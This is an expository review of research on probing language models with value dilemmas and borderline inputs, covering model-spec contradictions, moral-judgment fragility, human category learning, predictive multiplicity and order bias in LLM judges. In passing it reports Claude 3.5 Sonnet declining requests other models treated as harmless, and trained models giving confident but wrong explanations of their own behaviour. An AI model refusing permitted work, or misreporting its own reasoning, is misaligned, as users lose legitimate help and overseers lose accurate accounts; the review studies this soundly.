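Suppose one language model gives more weight to honesty than to loyalty, and another does the reverse. If a user asks whether to return a stranger's lost wallet, both will recommend returning it, because honesty favours it and loyalty isn't involved. Their answers can reveal the difference only when the two values conflict, such as when a user asks whether to tell a manager that a close friend has been inflating expenses. Questions without such a conflict have the same weakness as photographs in which every doctor wears both a coat and a stethoscope, because models that rely on different features or values give the same answers.

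*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with people's. The verdicts were similar when at least 90% of people agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' verdicts on one side differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a model that always sides with the majority is 5 points off when 95% of people agree but 50 points off when they are evenly split. The gap therefore shows that the models' verdicts were more one-sided than people's, but not necessarily that the models weighed the values differently.

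### A test with 300,000 dilemmas

The largest study of such conflicts is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier research had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. For each pair, they had language models write a user's question that made it hard to satisfy both values. They also produced versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. Their analysis covers more than 300,000 of these questions and twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

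In one scenario, an internet company serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge the poorer customers less. The question sets social equity against business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), with examples of answers. A judge model then scored each answer on both scales. The disagreement score for a question is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on the value where those scores varied more. If six models score 1 on that value and the other six score 4, the disagreement is 1.5. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 questions, and Zhang and colleagues report strong divergence across most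 of the models on more than 70,000.

For closer study, they selected questions with a disagreement of at least 1.5. One unusual model can be enough to reach this threshold. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 0, the disagreement is 1.66. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were most often the unusual ones, Grok because it answered requests that others declined and Claude because it declined requests that others considered harmless.

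The questions also don't strictly force a choice, because an answer can score low on both values. Tim gives an example from the data in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A volunteer on a police case asked how investigators recover deleted files, which set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Caution, which neither scale measured, seems to have outweighed both values.

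Some preferences varied by developer. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear pattern by developer. Zhang and colleagues caution that both the list of values and most of the judging came from Claude models, which may have biased these comparisons.

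### Disagreement and the written rules

Developers often train models to follow a specification, a document describing how they should behave. If the specification doesn't settle a conflict, training may push different models in different directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it, and answers whose compliance was unclear also counted as failures. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions and on 5.1% of those where the five models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% where they disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most.

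Zhang and colleagues argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault. For example, a user might ask for information that is useful for research but could also be dangerous. Giving it may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

The link with disagreement is real, but the judges still accepted at least one answer on about 90% of the most divisive questions. The judges also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most divisive questions on which all five answers failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal as reasonable pushback,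 which the specification allows, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected, citing a rule that lets users transform their own material.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty rule. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, they don't disagree at all. The researchers therefore examined the text of the Model Spec itself. They divided it into 405 rules, grouped related ones and asked a language model to find situations in which two rules of equal authority apply and no response satisfies both. The model proposed 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five.

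In one of the five cases, a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. One rule forbids the model from making changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires the code to run.

One contradiction can produce many dilemmas, which may partly explain why Xie and colleagues found only five contradictions while Zhang and colleagues report thousands of problem cases. Xie and colleagues also looked only for outright contradictions, not vague wording, and their method may have missed some.

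Vague wording raises a different problem, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls "ambiguity collapse". A model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion through which people usually work out what the term should mean. For instance, a manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may receive a name without learning that the model took the word to mean productivity rather than leadership.

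In the pricing scenario, a model that recommends one price for everyone may give fairness as much weight as Claude Opus 4 does, but interpret it as equal treatment. The two models would then differ in their concept of fairness rather than in the priority they give it, but we can't tell which kind of difference it is from their recommendations alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also disagree with the usual remedy, which is to make the rules more precise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between models from different companies to find unclear passages in a set of rules, then drafts more precise wording for a person to approve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that disagreement may reflect several defensible moral positions, and that making every model agree would only hide the choice between those positions,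 though they accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Precise wording seems clearly better for a rule about code, but their objection is much stronger for a rule about what benefits humanity, which they also discuss, because someone has to decide whose view the wording will adopt.

### Firm answers to hard questions

Models can disagree about a dilemma that isn't a borderline input for any of them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the disputes, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model, did so for 86.6%. Yet pairs of models agreed on only 71% of the disputes on average. Disagreement between models therefore doesn't reveal which inputs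 are borderline for a particular model, so an auditor has to sample that model repeatedly to find them.

A model can give the same verdict repeatedly and still change it when the story is told differently. In one dispute, the poster had questioned their anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the poster's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models then blamed the poster. Across the disputes, they estimate that changing how a story is told changes 15% to 25% of verdicts when a model's repeated answers hardly vary, and 35% to 55% when they vary a lot. Repeated sampling therefore helps to find verdicts that are easy to change, but it misses many of them.

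A firm verdict may also hide that the considerations are balanced. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, tested whether models recognise such a balance in someone else. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine and business, and described characters with different values. The models had to decide whether each character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". When a character gave equal weight to both sides, the correct answer was "ambiguous".

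GPT-5 was right about these evenly torn characters only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. Claude 4 Sonnet was right 51% of the time. Both were right about 95% of the time when the character saw both sides but favoured one, so Claude 4 Sonnet was better at telling the two situations apart and wasn't just answering "ambiguous" more often in general. A Mistral model scored highest on the torn characters (63%) but did worse than both on the characters who favoured one side (85%).

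The models sometimes expressed doubts in their reasoning but not in their answers. In one dilemma, an employee would lose her job unless someone debited a customer's account without consent. Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might see this as a necessary evil, then answered "no". Lee and colleagues tested models' judgments about a character's values, so their results don't directly measure how uncertain a model is about its own choice. But they are a reason not to treat a firm answer as a sign of a strong priority.

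Models readily express indecision in some settings. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. If the models had to name one value, all of these cases would look like preferences.

### Do the rankings hold in other settings?

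Researchers often combine many such choices into a ranking of values. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model in two ways, first from questions about the values themselves and then from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it always had to choose. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the questions about values, which left only its clearer preferences in that ranking. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few decisive choices remained that the rankings meant little.

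Rankings also change when a model writes a reply instead of picking an option. ConflictScope, a method that Liu, Ghate and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates scenarios in which two values from a chosen list conflict. It compares a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with its behaviour in simulated conversations, where another model plays the user. Mahajan and colleagues describe the results as a shift from "protective" values towards "personal" ones when models no longer had to pick between two options. A model may thus prioritise avoiding harm in a questionnaire but give more weight to a user's autonomy in conversation.

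Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar difference. The models blamed the poster alone in 38% of cases when instructed to choose a verdict, but in 9% when given only the story. Between 51% and 55% of verdicts changed between the structured formats and free replies. Some of this difference comes from classifying the free replies, since two people who labeled a sample agreed on only 66% of them. Even so, an auditor who wants to know how a chatbot will advise people should rely more on conversations than on multiple-choice questions.

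Assigned roles also change the ranking. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas such as whether a government should monitor all data to prevent terrorism. Models put more weight on security when playing a security official than when they had no role, and less when playing a civil-rights activist. This pattern held for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The role effect is weak evidence against stable priorities, because a model playing a role is following an instruction. A more relevant comparison, which involved no roles, was between a general questionnaire and concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, conformity ranked lower for nine of the ten models, while benevolence and tradition ranked higher for all ten.

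Tim's post is the most direct test of whether rankings from the dilemmas of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues predict behaviour elsewhere. Tim gave each value a strength θ for each model, so that value A beats value B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))), apart from a correction for questions that favour one side. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" was 7.10 above "narrative restraint", which implies it wins 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was 1.73, which implies 85%.

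Tim left some questions out when fitting the strengths. On these, the rankings predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% to 64% for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%. Tim then had an AI agent hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. The rankings usually predicted which value a model would favour, though less well for GPT-4.1 mini. They predicted differences between models only for some pairs of models. This test covered 20 pairs of values, which Tim chose because the rankings predicted large differences.

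The rankings failed to predict refusals. When Tim rewrote borderline requests to include values that a model ranked highly, the model generally wasn't more likely to comply. For example, Grok 4 ranked "academic excellence" highly, so Tim added a remark about doing well in a calculus exam to a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers. But the remark gives Grok 4 no academic reason to comply, so the result is weak evidence about whether it gives weight to academic excellence. A better test would use requests where refusing would actually undermine the value.

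Dilemmas can reveal both a model's priorities and gaps in its specification, but a single dilemma can't establish either. The evidence for stable priorities is good only for some models, and only for values that those models rank far apart. To show that Claude Opus 4 puts equity before profit, an auditor would need to find the same preference in other pricing questions, in several wordings and in conversation. To show a gap, the auditor would have to find that the specification gives no answer or two incompatible ones. The same dilemma may reveal both a priority and a gap, because when the specification leaves a question open, the model's answer has to come from something else in its training.

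## Do people learn more from borderline or from clear examples?

Two examples, one on each side of a threshold, can show where it lies, but only to a learner who knows which feature matters and remembers the examples. People often have to work out the feature as they go, and they forget what they saw. Most experiments on this question teach people a new category whose rule the experimenter has chosen. Fewer test whether people can learn how a model behaves. That task is different because a model can be wrong, and someone who knows the subject may predict the correct answer instead of the model's.

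### How people choose to teach

Khan and colleagues ran an experiment to see which examples people choose when teaching. Each of 31 participants sorted photographs of objects by how easily a person could grasp them with one hand, then taught the idea of graspability to a humanlike robot by holding up as few photographs as they thought necessary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Nobody began near their own boundary between graspable and not graspable. Fourteen showed examples of both extremes early and then tended to move towards the boundary, and another fourteen mostly worked along the scale from one end. The other three showed only graspable objects. Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

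The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing, so the experiment shows only what people expect to work. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) has the same limitation. In that study, 42 people edited handwritten digits that a program had misread, aiming to make the program read them correctly. They made larger changes than the standard algorithms do, and their edited digits were closer to prototypes of the correct class.

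### Learning a new category

In *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, Basu and Christensen (2013) taught people to classify drawings of mushrooms as safe or poisonous. The mushrooms varied in measurements such as stem width and cap height, and a weighted sum of the measurements determined which were poisonous. In a pilot experiment with three measurements, people who trained on the mushrooms closest to the boundary classified only 53.6% of the test mushrooms correctly, compared with 71.7% for people who trained on randomly chosen ones. Guessing would give 50%. The 13 people in the boundary condition also complained that it was frustrating and confusing, and Basu and Christensen dropped that condition from the main experiment.

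The main experiment used four measurements, and 54 people completed it. Each person learned one rule from 30 random examples and another from 30 examples presented in one of four other ways. The best method combined a coloured marker showing each example's difficulty, an easy-to-hard order, and a "coverage model", which chose examples of the kinds of mushroom it estimated the learner had not yet mastered. The 11 people who used this method scored 73%, compared with 61% after random examples. The marker and the easy-to-hard order without the coverage model gave a less certain gain of 8 points. The coverage model alone gave no gain, and it tended to choose hard examples.

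These groups are small, but the pilot result shows that people who see only borderline examples may learn almost nothing. It doesn't show that borderline examples are useless, since the best method allowed the hardest mushrooms from the 20th example onwards. Basu and Christensen also describe an earlier experiment by Castro and colleagues in which bisection worked well. People in that experiment had to find a boundary on a single scale of egg shapes, so they didn't have to work out how to combine several features. Bisection also approaches the boundary gradually.

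Even on a single scale, training only near the boundary can fail. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) taught 600 people to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Each person saw 20 training lines and then classified 60 new ones. The training lines were either in two clusters far from the boundary, in two clusters close to it, spaced evenly outwards from it, or random. The far-cluster and evenly spaced groups did best, with no significant difference between them, and the near-cluster group did worst.

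Patil and colleagues attribute this to limited memory. In their model, a person classifies a new line by recalling a few earlier lines that resemble it. If all the earlier lines were close to the boundary, the two categories look much alike in memory, and the person often recalls a line from the wrong one. For a learner with limited recall, the model predicted an error rate of 24.5% after training on the far clusters and 39.7% after training on the near ones. For a learner with much better recall, it predicted 21.6% after either, the lowest possible rate because some of the test labels were random. People's results were closer to the predictions for limited recall. When participants saw two lines from the near clusters side by side, 97% could pick the longer one, so poor eyesight wasn't the problem.

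The experiment's design favored clear examples in one respect, because the far clusters lay at equal distances from the boundary and a person who guessed the midpoint between them would be right. If a bank's income threshold were 40,000 and its clearest examples were applicants on 10,000 and 200,000, the same guess would be 65,000 too high. The comparison with random lines is also less informative than the others, because only the group shown random lines received inconsistent feedback, with similar lines sometimes belonging to different categories.

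### Does it ever help to start with hard cases?

Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration*, reported an exception. They trained people on examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. The order made no difference when people could work out the rule by explicit reasoning, but when the rule was difficult to put into words, people who started with the hardest examples did much better than the others.

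The proposed explanation is that clear examples can make a wrong rule look right. In the second task, the category of a striped pattern depended on both the width and the angle of its stripes. A person who looked at only one of the two could classify all the easy patterns correctly, but only about 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hard ones. Someone who started with the hard patterns would therefore notice sooner that the simple rule was failing and switch to a more intuitive way of learning.

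The benefit Spiering and Ashby reported from starting with difficult items probably isn't real, though the idea is reasonable. Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, ran four experiments with 176 students in total. Students spent 150 trials on either easy or hard patterns, then all moved on to the same patterns, and neither group had a reliable advantage. In each experiment, the data were at least 11 times as probable if the starting difficulty made no difference as if it had roughly the effect Spiering and Ashby reported.

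One of the four experiments repeated the original design in full. In its final test, the group that had started with the hard patterns scored 5 percentage points higher, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. That group had just practised on the easy patterns, while the other had just practised on the hard ones, so the gap might have come from the most recent training rather than the first.

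Edmunds and colleagues point out that the opposite effect, in which easy examples help with a later, harder task, has appeared many times in people and other animals. For example, animals that first learn to tell black from white can become better at distinguishing two similar greys than animals that train only on the greys. But the experiments by Edmunds and colleagues give little support to starting with easy examples either. With a few hundred trials and feedback on each one, the difficulty of the first examples may not matter much. An auditor who looks at 20 examples is more like the people who learned about mushrooms or lines.

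### Predicting a model's answers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) offers one of the closest comparisons of boundary examples and prototypes as explanations of a model. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students to test simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

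In one test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, students saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's answer to the edited version twice, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

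The boundary explanation changed an input one step at a time until the model's answer flipped, and showed the gap between the class scores after each step. The prototype explanation showed the stored example most similar to the input by the network's measure. LIME listed the features that most influenced the model's answer near the input, and Anchor gave a condition under which the answer would almost always stay the same. The composite explanation combined all four.

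| Explanation | Change in accuracy on new inputs (points) | Change in accuracy on edited inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain from prototypes was statistically significant, and it is weak evidence that prototypes are better than boundary examples. Each figure is uncertain by about 8 to 12 points in either direction, and the 7-point difference between the two methods is uncertain by about 14. With ten comparisons, there is also a roughly 28% chance that at least one would look this significant even if no explanation had any effect. The prototypes also came from a separate network that uses them to reach its answers, classifying each input by its closest prototype.

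The boundary examples for text were also poor. For a positive review of a "bittersweet" film, the model's answer flipped when the method changed the text to "A *sappy* film, simple in *link* but *unique* with human events." Hase and Bansal note that it is hard to tell from this example whether a different edit would also flip the answer. The edit changes three words and the sentence no longer makes sense, so it doesn't identify a concept. Better boundary examples might have helped more.

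Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions, so asking people which examples they find helpful is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict. This weakens the evidence from a larger study by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues review. Its 1,150 participants made drawings for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier failed, seeing examples of the intended class improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes didn't.

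### Borderline inputs in pairs

Antorán and colleagues got a clearer result from their user study of CLUE, their method for explaining a model's uncertainty. Each question showed a record the model was uncertain about next to one it was certain about, with the differences in red. Participants then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third record. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions, and the groups differed only in where the certain record came from.

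Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain record by altering the uncertain one. They were right 62% of the time both when other people had picked a similar real record and when the certain record was chosen at random, and 53% of the time when it came from a single step along the gradient.

All four groups saw an uncertain record and a certain one, so the study doesn't compare borderline examples with clear ones. The results suggest that an uncertain example is more useful next to a clear one that differs from it in the right features. The students also predicted the model's certainty rather than its answers. In half the questions, the model estimated a law student's academic performance as a number, so it had no decision boundary.

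Variety among examples can matter as well as contrast. The training examples with the most influence on a model are often near-duplicates of each other. In *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021), people predicted the model's behaviour more accurately when the examples were both influential and different from one another.

### When people can edit the inputs

People might learn more if they could look for the boundary themselves. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let 173 people do this with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, and saw the new answer and confidence after each edit. Each person made about 7.5 edits per review over 30 reviews, and so saw the model's response to around 225 texts.

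Even so, their guesses were right only 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the group, and explanations that highlighted important words didn't reliably help. Because every group could edit, the experiment can't show whether editing improved the guesses. Many participants also saw little of the boundary. Without explanations, they flipped the answer of the more complex, BERT-based model for only 12% to 15% of the reviews.

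One group did learn something useful about the BERT model. In the training phase, Arora and colleagues showed this group highlighted words in each review and lists of the words most associated with "genuine" and "fake", both taken from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. In later tests without these aids, the group flipped 32% of the model's answers, compared with 12% for people who had received no explanations. But it guessed the model's answers no better (56% against 57%). A person can learn that certain words push the model towards "fake" without knowing how all the words in a review add up. Similarly, an auditor may find a concept that affects a model's decisions and still be unable to predict those decisions.

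### Language models as observers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the observer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, has a predictor guess a model's answers to altered questions, both with and without seeing an explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues used five language models of different strengths as observers, which predicted how two Qwen models, one small and one large, would respond to edited prompts. The Qwen models' explanations didn't help the observers. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations of what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. Whether an explanation helped depended on how well the observer could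 already predict the responses without it.

It is risky to apply results from language-model observers to people. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), these observers can bypass the explanation. If the classifier is usually right, an observer can score well by classifying the text itself. The study uses groups of three classes that the classifier often confuses, and in one version the observer is instructed to reproduce the classifier's answer even when it disagrees. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as observers, which is a better safeguard because researchers can compare the two.

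### When borderline examples help a person

The answer depends largely on how many features the rule combines. If only one feature varies, as with the egg shapes, a person can home in on a threshold. If several vary, the person first needs clear examples to learn which ones matter. But clear examples can't show that a rule fails near the boundary if it works for all of them, as the rule based only on stripe width does. This is a good reason to include hard cases later, though it is disputed whether starting with them helps.

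Seeing two examples together should also make borderline ones easier to use, because a person doesn't have to remember one while looking at the other. Participants in the line experiment could easily compare two similar lines side by side, although training on such lines one at a time taught them little. The dermatologists who audited melanoma classifiers also compared pairs, and could name differences such as a pinker tint. This only works if the two examples differ in few respects and the person can see and name the differences.

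Prior knowledge probably also affects which kind of example teaches people more. People can usually guess how a good classifier will label a glowing film review, so seeing another one teaches them very little about the model. A review that seems clear to people but is borderline for the model is more informative, because it shows where the model departs from what people expect. People start with few sound expectations about fake hotel reviews, so clear cases may be more useful there at first. None of these experiments tested this directly.

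A direct test would show each group of people the same number of a model's decisions, but vary whether the decisions are close to the boundary or far from it, and whether they appear singly or in matched pairs. It should score people's predictions for clear and borderline inputs separately, because a single average could hide the fact that someone who trained near the boundary did badly overall but better on borderline inputs. Edmunds and colleagues separated scores by difficulty in one of their category experiments, and found no significant difference at any level between the group that started with easy examples and the group that started with hard ones.

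## How can borderline inputs mislead, and what do they miss?

Suppose the bank trains its loan model a second time on the same applications, and the income threshold moves from 40,000 to 41,000. The first model approves an applicant who earns 40,500, and the second refuses them. Both models use income in the same way, so an auditor learns nothing new about their concepts from the disagreement. But a second run could also produce a model that relies on savings instead, and then a borderline pair from the first model would reflect a reliance on income that arose by chance in training.

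### Would another training run move the boundary?

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as conflicting predictions from models that perform about equally well. The paper compares a baseline model with every model of the same type whose error rate is at most slightly higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would change. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if one of these models replaced the baseline. In the paper's smallest example, four linear classifiers each label 75 of 100 points correctly. Any two disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every point, at least one classifier disagrees with the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100%.

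Marx and colleagues found that, on a well-known dataset about which defendants reoffend, a model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These are worst cases, because they searched for the models that disagreed most, and simply training a second model might not produce that much disagreement. Accuracy also limits the conflict. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Models with error rates of 5% and 6% can disagree on at most 11% of cases, while error rates of 30% and 31% allow disagreement on up to 61%.

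Comparing labels can also exaggerate or hide a disagreement. With a 50% cutoff, an applicant whose probability of approval moves from 51% to 49% gets a new decision, while one who moves from 10% to 40% does not. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose estimated probability could change by more than a chosen amount.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the boundaries of image classifiers that started training from different random weights. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random, took 2,500 points in the plane through them, and counted how many points two runs labeled the same. Across 500 such planes, the runs agreed on an average of 84% of points for a standard convolutional network, 75% for a small vision transformer and 67% for an MLP-Mixer. Runs of wider convolutional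 networks agreed more. Different convolutional designs had similar boundaries, but the transformer's differed from theirs, so the boundary depends partly on the design.

Two runs that agree on 84% of points can still disagree about many images near a boundary, because the 84% includes points far from any boundary. If each run's boundary crosses the line between two images once, and the runs agree on 84% of that line, their crossing points are 16% of its length apart. An image on one run's boundary may then be a clear case for the other. The points in these planes are blends of photographs, though, and agreement on realistic images may be higher. The boundary was much less consistent when a fifth of the training labels were wrong and the network was only just large enough to fit them, breaking up into many small patches that changed from run to run.

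Fine-tuned language models have the same problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two copies of a model that are each right 60% of the time but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy, because both copies must be right on at least 20% of inputs. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) describes a way to predict such conflicts without retraining, by sampling the model's behaviour near an input's internal representation. If that behaviour is stable enough, other fine-tuned versions will probably give the input the same answer. There is no matching guarantee that they will disagree if the behaviour is unstable. The method also needs more than black-box access.

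How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the bank uses one particular model, the quirks that model picked up by chance in training are still facts about it, and the applicant on 40,500 is refused even if a model from another run would have approved them. A claim about what this kind of training produces needs several runs. The auditor should then find new borderline inputs in each run and check whether the same concept flips them, rather than check whether the old inputs are still borderline. If a concept mattered in only half of all possible runs, there would be about a 3% chance that it mattered in all of five random ones. The melanoma audit is reassuring, since darker pigmentation raised the logit in all 15 classifiers that learned from the original data.

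Marx and colleagues point out that two models can give the same predictions on all the training data and still differ in which feature matters, like the models that use the coat and the stethoscope. Agreement on labels is therefore not enough to show that two models rely on the same features. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model, and if the company retrains it every month, the findings may apply only to that month's version.

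### When a trivial cue breaks the tie

Many developers use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two answers. Suppose such a judge scores answers A and B on their merits, and the gap between the scores is spread evenly from −5 to 5 across pairs. It then adds 0.1 to the score of whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order changes the verdict only if the gap is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true of 2% of pairs.

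An auditor who studies only the closest 2% of answer pairs will find that swapping the order of the answers always flips the verdict, and may report that the judge decides by order. Among the closest 10%, swapping flips only a fifth of the verdicts. Across all pairs, the average gap in merit is 2.5 points, 25 times the 0.1-point bonus for coming first. At an exact tie, a cue worth 0.1 points changes the verdict just as a cue worth 3 points does, so a flip there is very weak evidence of how much a cue matters.

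The auditor can distinguish a strong cue from a weak one by testing inputs further from a tie. If the other answer is 2 points ahead, a cue worth 3 points still changes the verdict, but a cue worth 0.1 does not. If the judge's probabilities are available, the auditor can also measure the bonus directly. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) assume that the log-odds of preferring A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does, where θ is the preference for A and β is the bias towards the first answer. Subtracting the second figure from the first and dividing by 4 gives β.

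When the bias is large, order can change the verdict even if the judge strongly prefers one option. One of the simulated judges in their experiment had a β of about 1.4. Under their formula, order reverses this judge's more likely verdict even for some pairs where its preference alone would give odds of 16 to 1.

If the bias is a constant like this, order effects should be most common when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 language models as judges on pairs of answers to 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all the answers in the hard set, so those were closer in quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Between the easy and hard sets, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 7% to 25% for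 Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat, and for every other judge as well.

Some of this inconsistency has causes other than order. A judge may give different verdicts on two runs by chance, and a change from "better" to "tie" also counts as inconsistency. Feng and colleagues suspect that judges also apply different criteria to different pairs. When a judge first wrote down criteria for a question and used them for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%. People were inconsistent on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

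Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separate the effect of answer order from chance more clearly. On one set of questions, GPT-4 gave its most common choice 97% of the time when they repeated a prompt, but its verdict stayed the same only 82% of the time when they swapped the order of the answers. They also report that verdicts are more consistent across swaps when the gap in quality is larger, with many exceptions. Part of this relationship comes from how they estimate quality. They use each model's win rate and count inconsistent verdicts as ties, so a model whose every comparison flipped would have a win rate of 50% and an apparent gap of zero. The comparison by Feng and colleagues is better evidence because the verdicts don't determine which pairs count as close.

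Order can also matter when one option is clearly worse. *Tampered ML* (2026) had language models choose between a piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. In these cases, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation of its correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so the model could usually find the flaw but still chose the flawed version when the order was swapped. These pairs may have been near ties for the model, though an expert wouldn't call them that. The evidence suggests that order effects grow as answers get closer, but an auditor can't assume that pairs with an obvious winner are free of them.

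### Neighbours with different explanations

A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to one prediction. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis from a model. If the boundary near them is jagged, the gradient can make cholesterol the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other. With a smoother boundary, both patients get the same explanation.

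Hill and colleagues developed GPEC, a method for identifying inputs whose explanations may be unreliable in this way. It samples points on the decision boundary, using DeepDIG for neural networks. It then measures the distance d between these points along the boundary and converts it to a similarity of e^(−d). On a straight boundary, two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so that the route between them is three units long, their similarity is 0.05. To compare two patients, GPEC averages the similarities of boundary points, giving the most weight to those closest to each patient.

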